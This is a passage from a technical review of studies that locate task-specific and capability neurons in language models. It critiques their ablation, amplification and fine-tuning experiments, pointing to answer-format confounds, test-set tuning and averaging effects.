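| Inhibit random neurons | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Amplify located neurons | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Amplify random neurons | 55.5% | 54.9% |

The located neurons clearly matter to the model, since inhibiting equally many random ones hardly affected it. But Song and colleagues define a task-specific neuron as one with a large effect on its task and a minimal effect on others, and these neurons don't meet that definition. Inhibiting them lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 30 points, a loss of more than half. Inhibiting some sets even hurt other tasks more than their own. With the cause-and-effect neurons inhibited, the model kept 66% of its original accuracy on cause and effect but only 20% on news topics.

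Inhibiting the emotion neurons left only 12% of the original accuracy on sentiment, 12% on legal sentences and 13% on news topics. Song and colleagues point out that sentiment and emotion, the two most similar tasks, affect each other strongly, but similarity can't be the main reason for the drop on sentiment, since accuracy fell about as far on the other two tasks.

The answer format is a better candidate. With the neurons found for the sentiment task inhibited, the model scored 3.3% on that task, although guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. This suggests that the model had stopped giving either answer, and the sample outputs support this, since they are fluent but about something else. Special tokens mark where a turn ends and an answer begins, so the neurons that matter at those tokens may include many that make the model answer in the required form.

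Amplification helped little. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on cause and effect, by 2.5 on questions about a passage and by 0.3 on three other tasks. It fell on three tasks, including a drop of 7 points on legal sentences. Song and colleagues report an average of 54.0% for amplified tasks, but the eight scores they list average 55.9%. Both averages are below the unedited model's 56.8%.

### Good neurons and bad neurons

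NeuronLLM, the method of Li and colleagues, puts every task in multiple-choice form and looks for neurons that help or hurt performance. Each question comes with an instruction, a worked example and four lettered options. The method makes three versions of each question with the options in a different order, because a model can pick the right letter by luck or because it is biased towards that letter.

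Shuffling the options lowers the score of a neuron that only favours one letter. Suppose the model gives each option a probability of 1/4, and a neuron raises option B's logit. A slight rise in an option's logit increases its own probability at a rate of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and lowers each of the others at a rate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If B is right in one of the three versions and wrong in the other two, the neuron's effects on the right answer add up to 3/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1/16. A neuron that favours the right option in any position contributes 3/16 each time, or 9/16 in total. The letter-favouring neuron therefore gets a ninth of the other neuron's score. A fourth version, with the right answer in the remaining position, would have reduced its score to zero.

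For each version, the method uses integrated gradients to estimate a neuron's contribution, based on the probability of the right option against the three wrong ones. It adds the estimates from the three versions to get the neuron's score for that question. The 5,000 neurons with the highest scores go on a "good" list for the question, and the 5,000 with the lowest go on a "bad" list. If a neuron is good for one question and bad for another, the method treats it as ambiguous and sets its score to zero. For each remaining neuron, it adds up the scores from the questions where the neuron is on either list. The final sets are the 100 neurons with the highest totals and the 100 with the lowest.

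Li and colleagues worsen performance on a task by setting good neurons to zero and doubling bad ones, and improve it by doing the reverse. They change 100 neurons in total, about 0.03% of those in Llama 2-7B. The four tasks are naming the type of an entity, dividing a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. They use five questions per task to locate the neurons and 100 others to test them. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the unedited model, averaged over the tasks.

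| Model | Loss with NeuronLLM | Loss with best rival | Gain with NeuronLLM | Gain with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 51.4% | 34.6% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2% | 23.7% | 22.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | 33.0% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 6.6% |

Llama 2-7B's average accuracy was about 54% before editing, about 26% after the degrading edit, and about 63% after the enhancing edit. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the degrading edit removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. That left little for larger edits to remove, which is why editing 500 neurons instead of 100 only increased the relative loss on commonsense questions from 50.3% to 52.7%.

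For each task, Li and colleagues chose 50 questions that Llama 2-7B answered correctly in at least two of three versions and 50 that it didn't, so that accuracy could rise or fall. The starting accuracies therefore don't describe the datasets as a whole. Random edits produced almost no gain on the same questions, so this selection alone doesn't explain the improvements.

A more serious problem is how they set the balance between good and bad neurons. They tried every mix from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best result, apparently on the test questions. The rival methods find only good neurons, so they had no mix to tune. When NeuronLLM uses only good neurons, its loss on Llama 2-7B is 42.1%, which is still better than 34.6%, but the lead shrinks by more than half.

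The search over mixes also weakens the claim that good and bad neurons work best together. The search included all-good and all-bad options, so the best mix would nearly always do at least as well as either group alone, whether or not the groups interact. For sentiment in Llama 2-7B, the reported loss is 66.9% for both bad neurons alone and the best mix.

### Neurons that several tasks have in common

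Li and colleagues call a neuron common if it appears in the good sets, or in the bad sets, of at least two of the four tasks. Editing 100 common neurons changed performance on all four tasks, with average relative losses of 38.5% in Llama 2-7B, 53.0% in Baichuan 2-7B and 14.5% in Llama 2-13B.

In Baichuan, that is almost the same as the 54.2% loss from each task's own neurons. On sentiment and commonsense questions, the common neurons did more damage than the sets selected for those tasks. Much of the effect of a set located on one task can therefore come from neurons that are not specific to that task, and in that case the edit will carry over to many other tasks.

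What it carries over to is less clear. Li and colleagues take the common neurons as a sign of shared abilities, but the tasks also share their layout and lettered options. Shuffling removes most of the credit a neuron gets for favouring one letter, but not the credit it gets for helping the model match an option's content to its letter, which every question requires.

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, examined common neurons more closely. Their method, one of the rivals in Li and colleagues' comparison, looks for the neurons behind individual multiple-choice questions on school subjects or in different languages. It discards any neuron that turns up for more than 30% of the questions. Chen and colleagues computed which tokens each discarded neuron in Llama 2-7B makes more likely. One promoted "B" and another "C",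 while others promoted punctuation, names of months or words such as "and". Li and colleagues may have found different neurons, because the two methods score neurons differently, but these results show that answer format can produce common neurons in the same model.

After Li and colleagues replaced the common neurons with the next-ranked ones, the new sets mostly affected the tasks they came from. The replacements tended to lie in earlier layers. Because each task had only one dataset, the new sets could be specific to the dataset rather than the task. Wang and colleagues' experiment with tweets and film reviews comes closer to settling which it is.

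### Why enhancing a task can help another one

Li and colleagues found that suppressing a task's specific neurons did little harm to performance on other tasks, while strengthening the same neurons sometimes improved it.

Li and colleagues explain this by proposing that an ability helps a task only once its strength passes a threshold. Suppose two tasks could both use an ability that is currently too weak to help with the second. Suppressing its neurons hurts only the first task, because the second wasn't relying on them. Strengthening them may raise the ability above the threshold and improve the second task. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it.

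If they are right, ablation underestimates how many tasks a neuron could help. A neuron that looks specific to one task in every ablation experiment might still be worth strengthening for another. Their explanation doesn't predict which other tasks will benefit, though, and some get worse. In a separate experiment on Llama 2-7B, Li and colleagues enhanced sentiment and commonsense reasoning with larger sets of task-specific neurons. They counted how many questions the model understood, meaning it got at least two of the three versions right.

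| Neurons enhanced | Change in sentiment questions understood | Change in commonsense questions understood |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +30% | −6% |
| Commonsense | −18% | +28% |

Both edits helped the task they came from and harmed the other. This could be because the same neuron helps one task and hinders the other, as Li and colleagues conclude. It could also be a side effect of changing 500 to 1,200 neurons at once. Comparing the edits with changes to equally large random sets of neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

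### Newer models and units that interact

Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 both date from 2023. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Qwen 3 8B. Their units are single numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons. On twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, they added a fixed amount to the activation of each of 64 units.

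The prompts gave no examples of the task. On the six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, the edit raised Qwen 3's average accuracy from 4% to 87%. The gain was this large partly because, without examples, the model probably had too little information to identify the task, so the edit could succeed by switching on a task the model could already perform. Li and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, had a different goal. They tried to improve a model that already had instructions and at least one worked example.

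Ernst and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about adding up scores for individual neurons. In an English-to-French task, some of the 16 units with the highest predicted benefit lowered the score of the right answer. The best strength for one unit also depended on the strength set for another. Their full method therefore repeatedly revises which units to change and how strongly. When they instead chose the units once and scaled them all by the same factor, the 87% fell to 53%. NeuronLLM also chooses its neurons once, and only doubles or zeroes them, so it may be missing better combinations.

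Ernst and colleagues also found shared units, in a setting without lettered options. For each of 150 concepts, from points of grammar to subject matter, they located a set of 256 units in Gemma 2 9B that make the model bring the concept into free text. Of these units, 81 were in more than 80% of the sets. The overlap can't come from a multiple-choice format, but any change to the model's output may have to go through these units, whatever the concept.

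## Finding ability neurons from what many examples share

A neuron that matters for one prompt may only reflect that prompt's wording, but if it matters for hundreds, it probably does something they all require. Huang and colleagues built a method on this idea and call the neurons it finds capability neurons. They turned to it after testing existing methods for finding where a model stores a single fact and concluding that none of them could.

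### Why single facts were hard to locate

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword the prompt for each one four times, and located each fact in GPT-J separately from each of the five versions. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" should lead to the same place. Huang and colleagues tested the method of Dai and colleagues this way, along with ROME, a technique for rewriting facts that points to whole layers, and knowledge circuits, which points to a chain of connected components.

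Two versions of a fact shared, on average, only 37.3% of their neurons, 32.7% of their layers, and 7.2% of their chains. The paper's introduction gives different figures for the three methods, but the main text, the summary table and the conference slides of Huang and colleagues all match these.

Low agreement shows that a single prompt is an unreliable way to locate a fact, though the fact may still have a location. Each prompt yielded about 15 neurons out of several hundred thousand, so two random sets would almost never share a neuron, and 37.3% is far above chance. Dai and colleagues had anticipated the problem by scoring several prompts for each fact and keeping only the neurons that enough of those prompts shared. Huang and colleagues' method extends this step from rewordings of one fact to all the problems in a dataset.

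### Asking for a sum and asking for code

To find out what prompts of one kind have in common, Huang and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "provides the correct answer for 1+1=?" and "programs Python code for 1+1=?". Both prompts in a pair contain the same sum but call for different abilities. The researchers used integrated gradients to locate neurons for each prompt and reported three rates.

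| Prompts compared | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|
| The two prompts in a pair, averaged over all pairs | 15.6% |
| All requests for an answer | 7.3% |
| All requests for code | 8.6% |

They take these rates as a sign that an individual piece of knowledge has no fixed location, while the common element of many prompts does. Prompts with the same sum overlap more than prompts that call for the same ability, but this doesn't contradict their view, because the rates aren't comparable. The 15.6% is an average over pairs, while the 7.3% and 8.6% count only neurons that the method picked for every prompt of that kind. Adding prompts can shrink that set but never enlarge it. If the method picked a neuron on 99% of prompts, independently each time, the neuron would have a 0.004% chance of being picked on all 1,000. A shared set of 7.3% or 8.6% would therefore be remarkably consistent, and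 better evidence for the researchers' view than their comparison.

It's unclear what total the percentages are based on, though. The printed formula divides by the number of neurons in the whole model, but the actual denominator was probably smaller. In a model the size of GPT-J, 7.3% of all neurons would be more than 30,000 located per prompt, compared with about 15 in the experiment on facts.

Repeated wording could also explain a consistent core of neurons. The instruction is identical in all prompts of one kind, so a neuron that responds to "Python" could appear in every request for code. Varying the wording across prompts would have removed most such neurons. A fairer comparison would also measure the average overlap between two requests for an answer that use different sums, and compare it with the 15.6%.

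### From one prompt to a whole dataset

The method itself scores each neuron with integrated gradients and averages over the answer and the dataset:

Score = average over examples of (1/Y) × Σₘ aₘ × ∫₀¹ Pₘ′(α·aₘ) dα

Here Y is the number of tokens in the right answer, aₘ is the neuron's activation when the model is about to produce token m, and Pₘ is the probability of that token given the question and the answer's earlier tokens.

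Averaging a neuron's effect over examples doesn't quite select the neurons that many examples share. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of the right answer by 1 percentage point on each of 1,000 problems, so its score is 0.010. Another raises it by 60 points on 20 problems and has no effect on the rest, so its score is 0.012. The second neuron ranks higher, even though it affects only 2% of the problems. Counting the examples on which a neuron has a noticeable effect would come closer to the stated aim.

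Huang and colleagues then keep the outliers, meaning neurons for which

|score − average score| > σ × spread of the scores

with σ set to 6 unless they state otherwise. They write the spread as a variance, but this is probably a slip for the standard deviation. Scores are changes in probability, so they are small. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the variance would be 0.000001, and a cut-off of six variances would let nearly every neuron through. In fact only 0.08% to 0.28% of neurons pass. In Llama 2-7B, GSM8K yields 0.14%, or about 490 neurons.

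The formula uses an absolute value, so the set includes neurons with very negative scores, which lower the probability of the right answer. Li and colleagues treat these "bad" neurons separately, but Huang and colleagues zero them along with the good ones, so the damage they measure is the net effect of harmful and helpful changes.

### High agreement between two halves of a dataset

The neurons located on one half of GSM8K largely matched those located on the other half, which was typical of the datasets and models tested. The table gives the overlap as an average share.

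| Model | GSM8K | Meta_Math | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 96.4% | 94.3% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 94.3% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-J | 95.7% | 83.6% | 87.6% | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Meta_Math is a second set of maths problems, IMDb contains film reviews, and Code25K contains code snippets. The method finds nearly the same neurons each time, whereas sets this small would overlap by less than 0.3% by chance. Huang and colleagues infer that the examples in a dataset share something and that the neurons reflect it.

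Averages can agree this well even if individual examples have very little in common. If the scores from two single examples correlate at r across neurons, the averages over two separate groups of m examples correlate at

m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.05, single examples are almost unrelated, yet the averages soon agree:

| Examples in each half | Correlation between halves |
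|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 0.98 |

Each half of the GSM8K sample had 800 problems. The same averaging explains why the researchers' agreement rates rose with the number of examples and then levelled off, although a correlation over all neurons is different from an overlap between outliers. The averaging also makes one of their comparisons unfair. They present 96.4% for their method against 37.3% for Dai and colleagues' as a measure of quality, but the 96.4% comes from comparing averages over 800 problems, and the 37.3% from comparing single prompts.

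Cruder methods also find similar neurons across prompts from the same dataset. *SelectInfer* (2026), a paper on running language models on small devices, selected the 40% of neurons that were most active on a group of ten prompts. The neurons selected from ten such groups within the same dataset overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5%, depending on the dataset, while those selected from different datasets overlapped by 24% to 26%. If the measure is the Jaccard index, the overlap between datasets is about what chance would produce.

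*RACE* (2026), which introduces a method for finding neurons that behave consistently, reports a similar gap. It selected the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each of three domains, and the Jaccard index across all three sets was 0.085, compared with about 0.00003 expected by chance. The domains therefore share some neurons, but most of those selected for each domain are not common to all three. Stable neurons need to be tested on other datasets before they can be called ability-level neurons.

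### What erasing the neurons did

Huang and colleagues set the weights of the located neurons to zero and measured accuracy on the dataset used to locate them. A lower σ loosens the cut-off and selects more neurons.

| Neurons erased | Emotion, 7B | Code25K, 7B | Emotion, 13B | Code25K, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 40.8% | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| Random (σ = 6) | 17.5% | 40.7% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
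| Located, σ = 12 | 10.4% | 34.1% | 2.5% | 20.5% |
| Located, σ = 6 | 3.4% | 32.8% | 5.4% | 18.1% |
| Located, σ = 3 | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.3% | 22.0% |

The models are Llama 2 7B and 13B. Removing the same number of random neurons barely affected them, so the located neurons matter for Emotion and code.

The paper is mainly known for its maths neurons, but it has no evidence that removing them harms maths. Before any editing, the 7B model scored 0.00% on GSM8K and the 13B model 0.38%, so the experiment could not have shown a meaningful drop in accuracy.

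Erasing one dataset's neurons also damaged performance on others. In the 7B model, erasing the GSM8K neurons lowered accuracy by 16 points on Emotion and 37 on IMDb, while erasing the Emotion neurons lowered it by 14 and 36. The neurons found on maths problems were therefore at least as important for judging feelings as those found on the Emotion dataset. Erasing the code neurons lowered the Emotion score by 16 points and the code score by only 8. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in Huang and colleagues' slides that enhancing and erasing the neurons has "little impact on other types of datasets".

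In the 13B model, erasing the GSM8K neurons raised accuracy on IMDb by 36 points, while the same kind of edit caused a large drop in another model. This suggests that the edit changed how the models answer rather than how well they judge film reviews.

### Training only the located neurons

The researchers also trained only the located neurons on each dataset and, as a control, separately trained an equal number of random neurons. In a second control, they set the located neurons to zero and trained the remaining 99.85%. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the training data.

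| Model and cut-off | Neurons trained | GSM8K | Emotion | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, σ = 6 | Random | 5.25% | 14.99% | 53.05% |
| | All but the located | 25.06% | 49.99% | 46.48% |
| | Located | 25.75% | 44.93% | 55.68% |
| Llama 2-7B, σ = 3 | Random | 23.75% | 26.79% | 53.47% |
| | All but the located | 25.19% | 19.29% | 42.77% |
| | Located | 26.31% | 51.62% | 56.02% |
| GPT-J, σ = 3 | Random | 25.69% | 28.54% | 51.07% |
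| | All but the located | 32.00% | 38.71% | 48.50% |
| | Located | 27.38% | 48.58% | 52.53% |

Training the located neurons gave the best average result across the three datasets in every case. The advantage was largest on Emotion, where it beat training random neurons by 20 to 30 points. The models also learned faster, scoring 23% to 25% on GSM8K after one training pass, compared with 0.00% when random neurons were trained.

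The selection method may explain some of this speed. The researchers chose neurons whose activations strongly affect the probability of the answer, so a small change to those neurons' weights probably changes the output more than the same change elsewhere. All groups used the same learning rate, and a higher rate for the random neurons might have closed part of the gap. Even at the shared rate, the random neurons nearly caught up on GSM8K within five passes at σ = 3.

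The GSM8K scores look suspicious. Huang and colleagues report 27 of them, covering three stages of training. Five are below 6%, one is 32.00%, and the other 21 are between 23% and 28%, regardless of which neurons they trained or for how long. They don't say how many multiple-choice options there were, but guessing among four would score 25%. The most likely explanation is that the untrained models didn't answer in the required form, and training taught them to pick an option without teaching them much maths.

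The only score that stands out, 32.00%, came from GPT-J after the researchers zeroed the supposed capability neurons and trained the rest. Training everything except the located neurons also gave a better result on Emotion in Llama 2-7B at σ = 6. This control shows that a model can learn these tasks without the located neurons, because other neurons can take over whatever they contributed before training. It doesn't show that the located neurons are a bad choice, since it had over 600 times as many neurons to train.

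### Results on datasets that played no part in the training

Huang and colleagues then trained neurons on one dataset and measured accuracy on the others. In the main text, they present the GSM8K neurons as the clearest success. Training these neurons on GSM8K raised accuracy on Meta_Math by 22 points, "with little impact on other datasets". The corresponding results for the controls are in the appendices. The table combines both sets of results for Llama 2-7B, as changes in percentage points.

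| Trained on | Neurons trained | GSM8K | Meta_Math | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Located | +25 | +22 | −4.1 | +10 | +12 |
| GSM8K | Random | +5.2 | +3.4 | −3.8 | +7.3 | +12 |
| GSM8K | All but the located | +25 | +24 | −4.5 | −29 | +5.2 |
| Emotion | Located | +24 | +25 | +26 | +35 | +12 |
| Emotion | Random | 0 | 0 | −2.6 | +9.1 | +12 |
| Emotion | All but the located | +1.4 | +0.4 | +32 | −26 | +4.5 |
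| Code25K | Located | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +15 |
| Code25K | Random | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | +0.3 | +12 |

The claim about the GSM8K neurons is better supported than the raw gains suggest once they are compared with random neurons. Using the GSM8K neurons raised scores by 10 points on IMDb and 12 on code, but using random neurons raised them by 7.3 and 12. The choice of neurons made much difference only on Meta_Math.

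Training the Emotion neurons on Emotion, however, raised Meta_Math by 25 points and GSM8K by 24. The Meta_Math gain was larger than the one from training the GSM8K neurons on maths problems. Training on emotion labels can't have taught the model arithmetic, and the answer format explains the gains much better. The researchers list multiple choice as a requirement of both maths datasets and both language datasets, but not of Code25K. Training on Emotion would teach a model to pick an option, which is enough to go from zero to about 25% on maths. Training on Code25K, which wouldn't teach this, left both maths scores at zero.

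Zeroing the Emotion neurons and training the others raised accuracy by 32 points on Emotion but by only 1.4 points on GSM8K. The located neurons therefore seem to affect what carries over, but they may contribute only the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

In GPT-J, the choice of neurons hardly affected transfer between the maths datasets. Training on GSM8K raised the Meta_Math score by 26 points with located neurons and by 24 with random ones. Training the located neurons on GSM8K also raised the IMDb score by 51 points, as much as training the Emotion neurons on Emotion did, so the claim of "little impact on other datasets" doesn't hold for this model. The IMDb task is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-J must have started below that to gain 51 points, which again suggests that it learned how to answer.

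Meta_Math may also be a weak example of an unseen task. It comes from a 2023 paper subtitled "Bootstrap Your Own Mathematical Questions", so its problems are probably new versions of existing ones, and GSM8K is a likely source. The two datasets are also nearly the same when judged by the neurons located on them, which overlap by 92% on average, close to the 94% to 96% for two halves of either dataset.

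Emotion and IMDb are a better pair for this purpose because both concern sentiment but involve different tasks. Their neurons overlapped by 43%, but GSM8K's neurons overlapped with Emotion's by 40% and with IMDb's by 42%. If the method had found neurons for judging sentiment, the two sentiment datasets should share clearly more neurons with each other than with a set of maths problems. The overlap of about 40% probably comes from neurons used for reading, answering multiple-choice questions, or language in general. Code25K's neurons overlapped with those of the other four datasets by only 13% to 15%.

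Huang and colleagues summarise all this by averaging the changes on datasets that played no part in the training.

| Model and cut-off | Random | All but the located | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, σ = 6 | +3.20 | −3.31 | +11.18 |
| Llama 2-7B, σ = 3 | +5.20 | −5.58 | +9.43 |
| GPT-J, σ = 6 | +9.00 | +14.73 | +17.66 |

They conclude that training the located neurons brings a more general improvement. The averages support this for the datasets they chose and suggest a practical use for the method, because training nearly all of Llama 2-7B harmed performance elsewhere. However, nearly three-quarters of the gain in the top row comes from training on Emotion, and about half of that comes from higher scores on the two maths datasets. The average counts this rise as generalisation, but it can't show whether the model gained an ability or learned an answer format.

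These experiments would be much more informative with free-text answers, a model that can already do some GSM8K problems, or a second maths dataset that doesn't resemble GSM8K. The study shows that averaging over a dataset finds stable neurons that the model depends on and that are efficient to train. But the evidence for calling them "capability" neurons comes from the transfer experiments, and the format explains those results at least as well.

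### Selecting neurons on several formats or datasets

Huang and colleagues could have averaged their scores for the five datasets before choosing neurons. But averaging the scores for GSM8K and Meta_Math would hardly have changed the selection, given the 92% overlap.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used much more varied problems. They gave three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations in three formats: bare sums, Python code and word problems. Unlike the "1+1" prompts, all three formats, including the code, call for the same number as the answer. For each format and each of the four operations, they located neurons on 100 problems the model had solved. They narrowed the candidates with attribution patching, ranked them with exact activation patching, and kept only those that ranked highly in all three formats.

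Requiring a high rank in every format is stricter than averaging, because a neuron that is useless in one format can't qualify by being very useful in another. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the Jaccard index for the three sets peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell as the sets grew, whereas chance alone would have made it rise. The neurons common to all formats are therefore concentrated among the most important ones, and lower-ranked neurons are more specific to a format.

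Naganna and colleagues also studied calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures. For multiplication, copying the shared neurons corrected 80% to 85%, and copying random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the formats use the same mechanism and that the failures come from that mechanism's state.

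That claim may be too strong, because they copied activations from late layers, at the position where the model is about to give its answer. By then the model has mostly computed the number in the successful run, so copying may transfer the answer itself. The most common kinds of shared neuron in their breakdown respond to properties of the result, such as its digits or size, rather than to the numbers in the question. The experiment gives good evidence that the formats share neurons for producing a numerical answer, but weaker evidence that they share the calculation.

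They also used all three formats to select neurons, which left none to test as an unseen task. To compare pooling with single-format selection directly, they could have selected one set of neurons on two formats and another set of the same size on one of those formats, then tested both sets on the third.

The closest result to such a comparison concerns training data. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) uses neuron activations to choose the 10% of examples on which to train a model. Choosing examples by an activation pattern that combined several capabilities gave better overall results than using the pattern for any single capability. The pattern from TydiQA, a multilingual question set, carried over poorly and sometimes made results worse. This is consistent with the case for pooling, but the method selects training examples rather than neurons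 to change. The combined pattern also seems to have drawn on the same capabilities that the test covered, in which case the test included no unseen tasks.

In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B attempt each problem several times and looked for feed-forward neurons whose average activation differed between correct and incorrect attempts. Whenever a classifier predicted a failure, they pushed those neurons towards their values in correct attempts. On seven maths and coding benchmarks, neurons found on AIME, a separate maths competition, gave accuracy at least as high as neurons found on the benchmark itself. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.32% to 89.08% with GSM8K's own neurons and to 89.39% with AIME's. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, it rose from 77.18% to 79.19% with HumanEval's own neurons and to 80.54% with AIME's.

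The differences between the two sources of neurons are tiny. On the AMC-12 competition, the percentages imply a difference of one right answer out of 91. Selecting neurons on the target dataset therefore gave no advantage, perhaps because the method compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Both attempts share the wording and format, so most neurons for those should drop out, which is also the aim of pooling several datasets. However, the remaining neurons can't be specific to maths, since they also help with code.

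Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, report a similar near-tie with a different method. Their units are single numbers in the hidden state, not feed-forward neurons, and they score each one over the whole written solution by its influence on whether the final answer is right. Amplifying units found on GSM8K raised a small Qwen maths model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.41% to 84.61%, while amplifying units found on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, raised it to 84.08%. The difference between the two improved scores is within the margin of error.

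In both cases, pooling had little room to improve the selection, because neurons from a single other dataset already did about as well as those from the target dataset. Pooling could matter more for methods like Huang and colleagues', which keep any neuron that helps with the answer, including those that help with its format. No study found so far directly compares edits to pooled and single-dataset neurons on an unseen task.

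## Whether related tasks use the same neurons

Pooling datasets adds less if the neurons found using a single task already matter for related tasks. Testing this requires many tasks, some closely related and some not, with a separate set of neurons found for each.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues divided 46 tasks into four domains, or broad abilities, that depend on different networks of regions in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers.

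| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" / "The actress" | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck / an iron chain dropped into water | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won / lost the competition | joyful / sad |

The formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic, code and simple algorithms. The groups come from brain research, not from the model's neurons, so the grouping isn't circular. It still involves some guesswork, because many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner.

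Han and colleagues studied six models. They used a task with a model only if it got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored neurons by attribution patching at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1% for each task.

The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. In Mistral-Small-24B, the figures were 11.1% and 3.2%. Of the 1,311 top neurons selected for each task in that model, two tasks in the same domain shared about 260 and two in different domains shared about 80, compared with one or two by chance. Even tasks in the same domain therefore differ in most of their top neurons. The top neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, so the domains differ more in which neurons they use than in which layers.

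Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks using only the overlaps. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. They set the number of clusters to four in advance, so the result is evidence for where the boundaries between domains lie, but not for how many domains there are.

### What one task's neurons do to another task

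Han and colleagues tested each task's neurons on every other task, because overlap doesn't show that an edit carries over. They ran the model on a problem from one task, but set the neurons located on the other to the values they would have on an alternative version of that problem. For example, the model might have to pick the fifth item from a list in a piece of code, while the neurons located on addition are set to their values for picking the second item. If this makes the model pick the wrong item, the code task depends on neurons that addition also uses.

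Across 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The table groups the results by the domain the neurons came from.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
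| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most weight in the overall average loss of 25.9 points, because it accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points.

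The evidence that edits carry over from one social reasoning task to another is weak. The difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Social tasks lost 3.7 points when the neurons came from other domains, almost half of the 7.9 points they lost when the neurons came from other social tasks. Social tasks did share significantly more neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains.

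All these losses come from feeding the neurons misleading values, and zeroing the neurons did much less damage. When Han and colleagues zeroed one physical task's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the other physical tasks lost 3.7 points and tasks in other domains lost 0.6. For social reasoning, the corresponding losses were 1.5 and 0.6 points. Related tasks still lost more than unrelated ones, but zeroing the neurons of one physical task is not enough to switch off physical reasoning.

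How far an edit carries over to other tasks also depends on how many neurons it changes. The table shows the overlap averaged over the six models and the losses from misleading values in Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
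| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Editing 5% of neurons instead of 0.05% roughly triples the loss on related tasks but increases the loss on unrelated tasks fourteenfold. The highest-scoring neurons are therefore the most domain-specific, and larger edits carry over more partly because they are less specific to the domain.

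### Whether the wording explains the grouping

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the grouping could reflect the wording of the problems rather than how the models solve them. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small older model that does well on the language tasks but rarely gets both versions of a reasoning problem right. Overlap was still 2.67 times higher within domains than across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). So the same problems produce little separation between the reasoning domains in a model that rarely solves them.

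This control is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a problem. Its neuron scores on those tasks may be mostly noise, which would hide any grouping by vocabulary or reasoning.

Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best was SBERT, a model that compares the meanings of sentences. Its clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for clusters based on neurons. They then predicted the neuron overlap of two tasks from how similar their prompts were and whether they shared a domain. The domain still mattered with every measure, but its coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three cruder measures. Similar meaning seems to account for much of the overlap, but not all of it.

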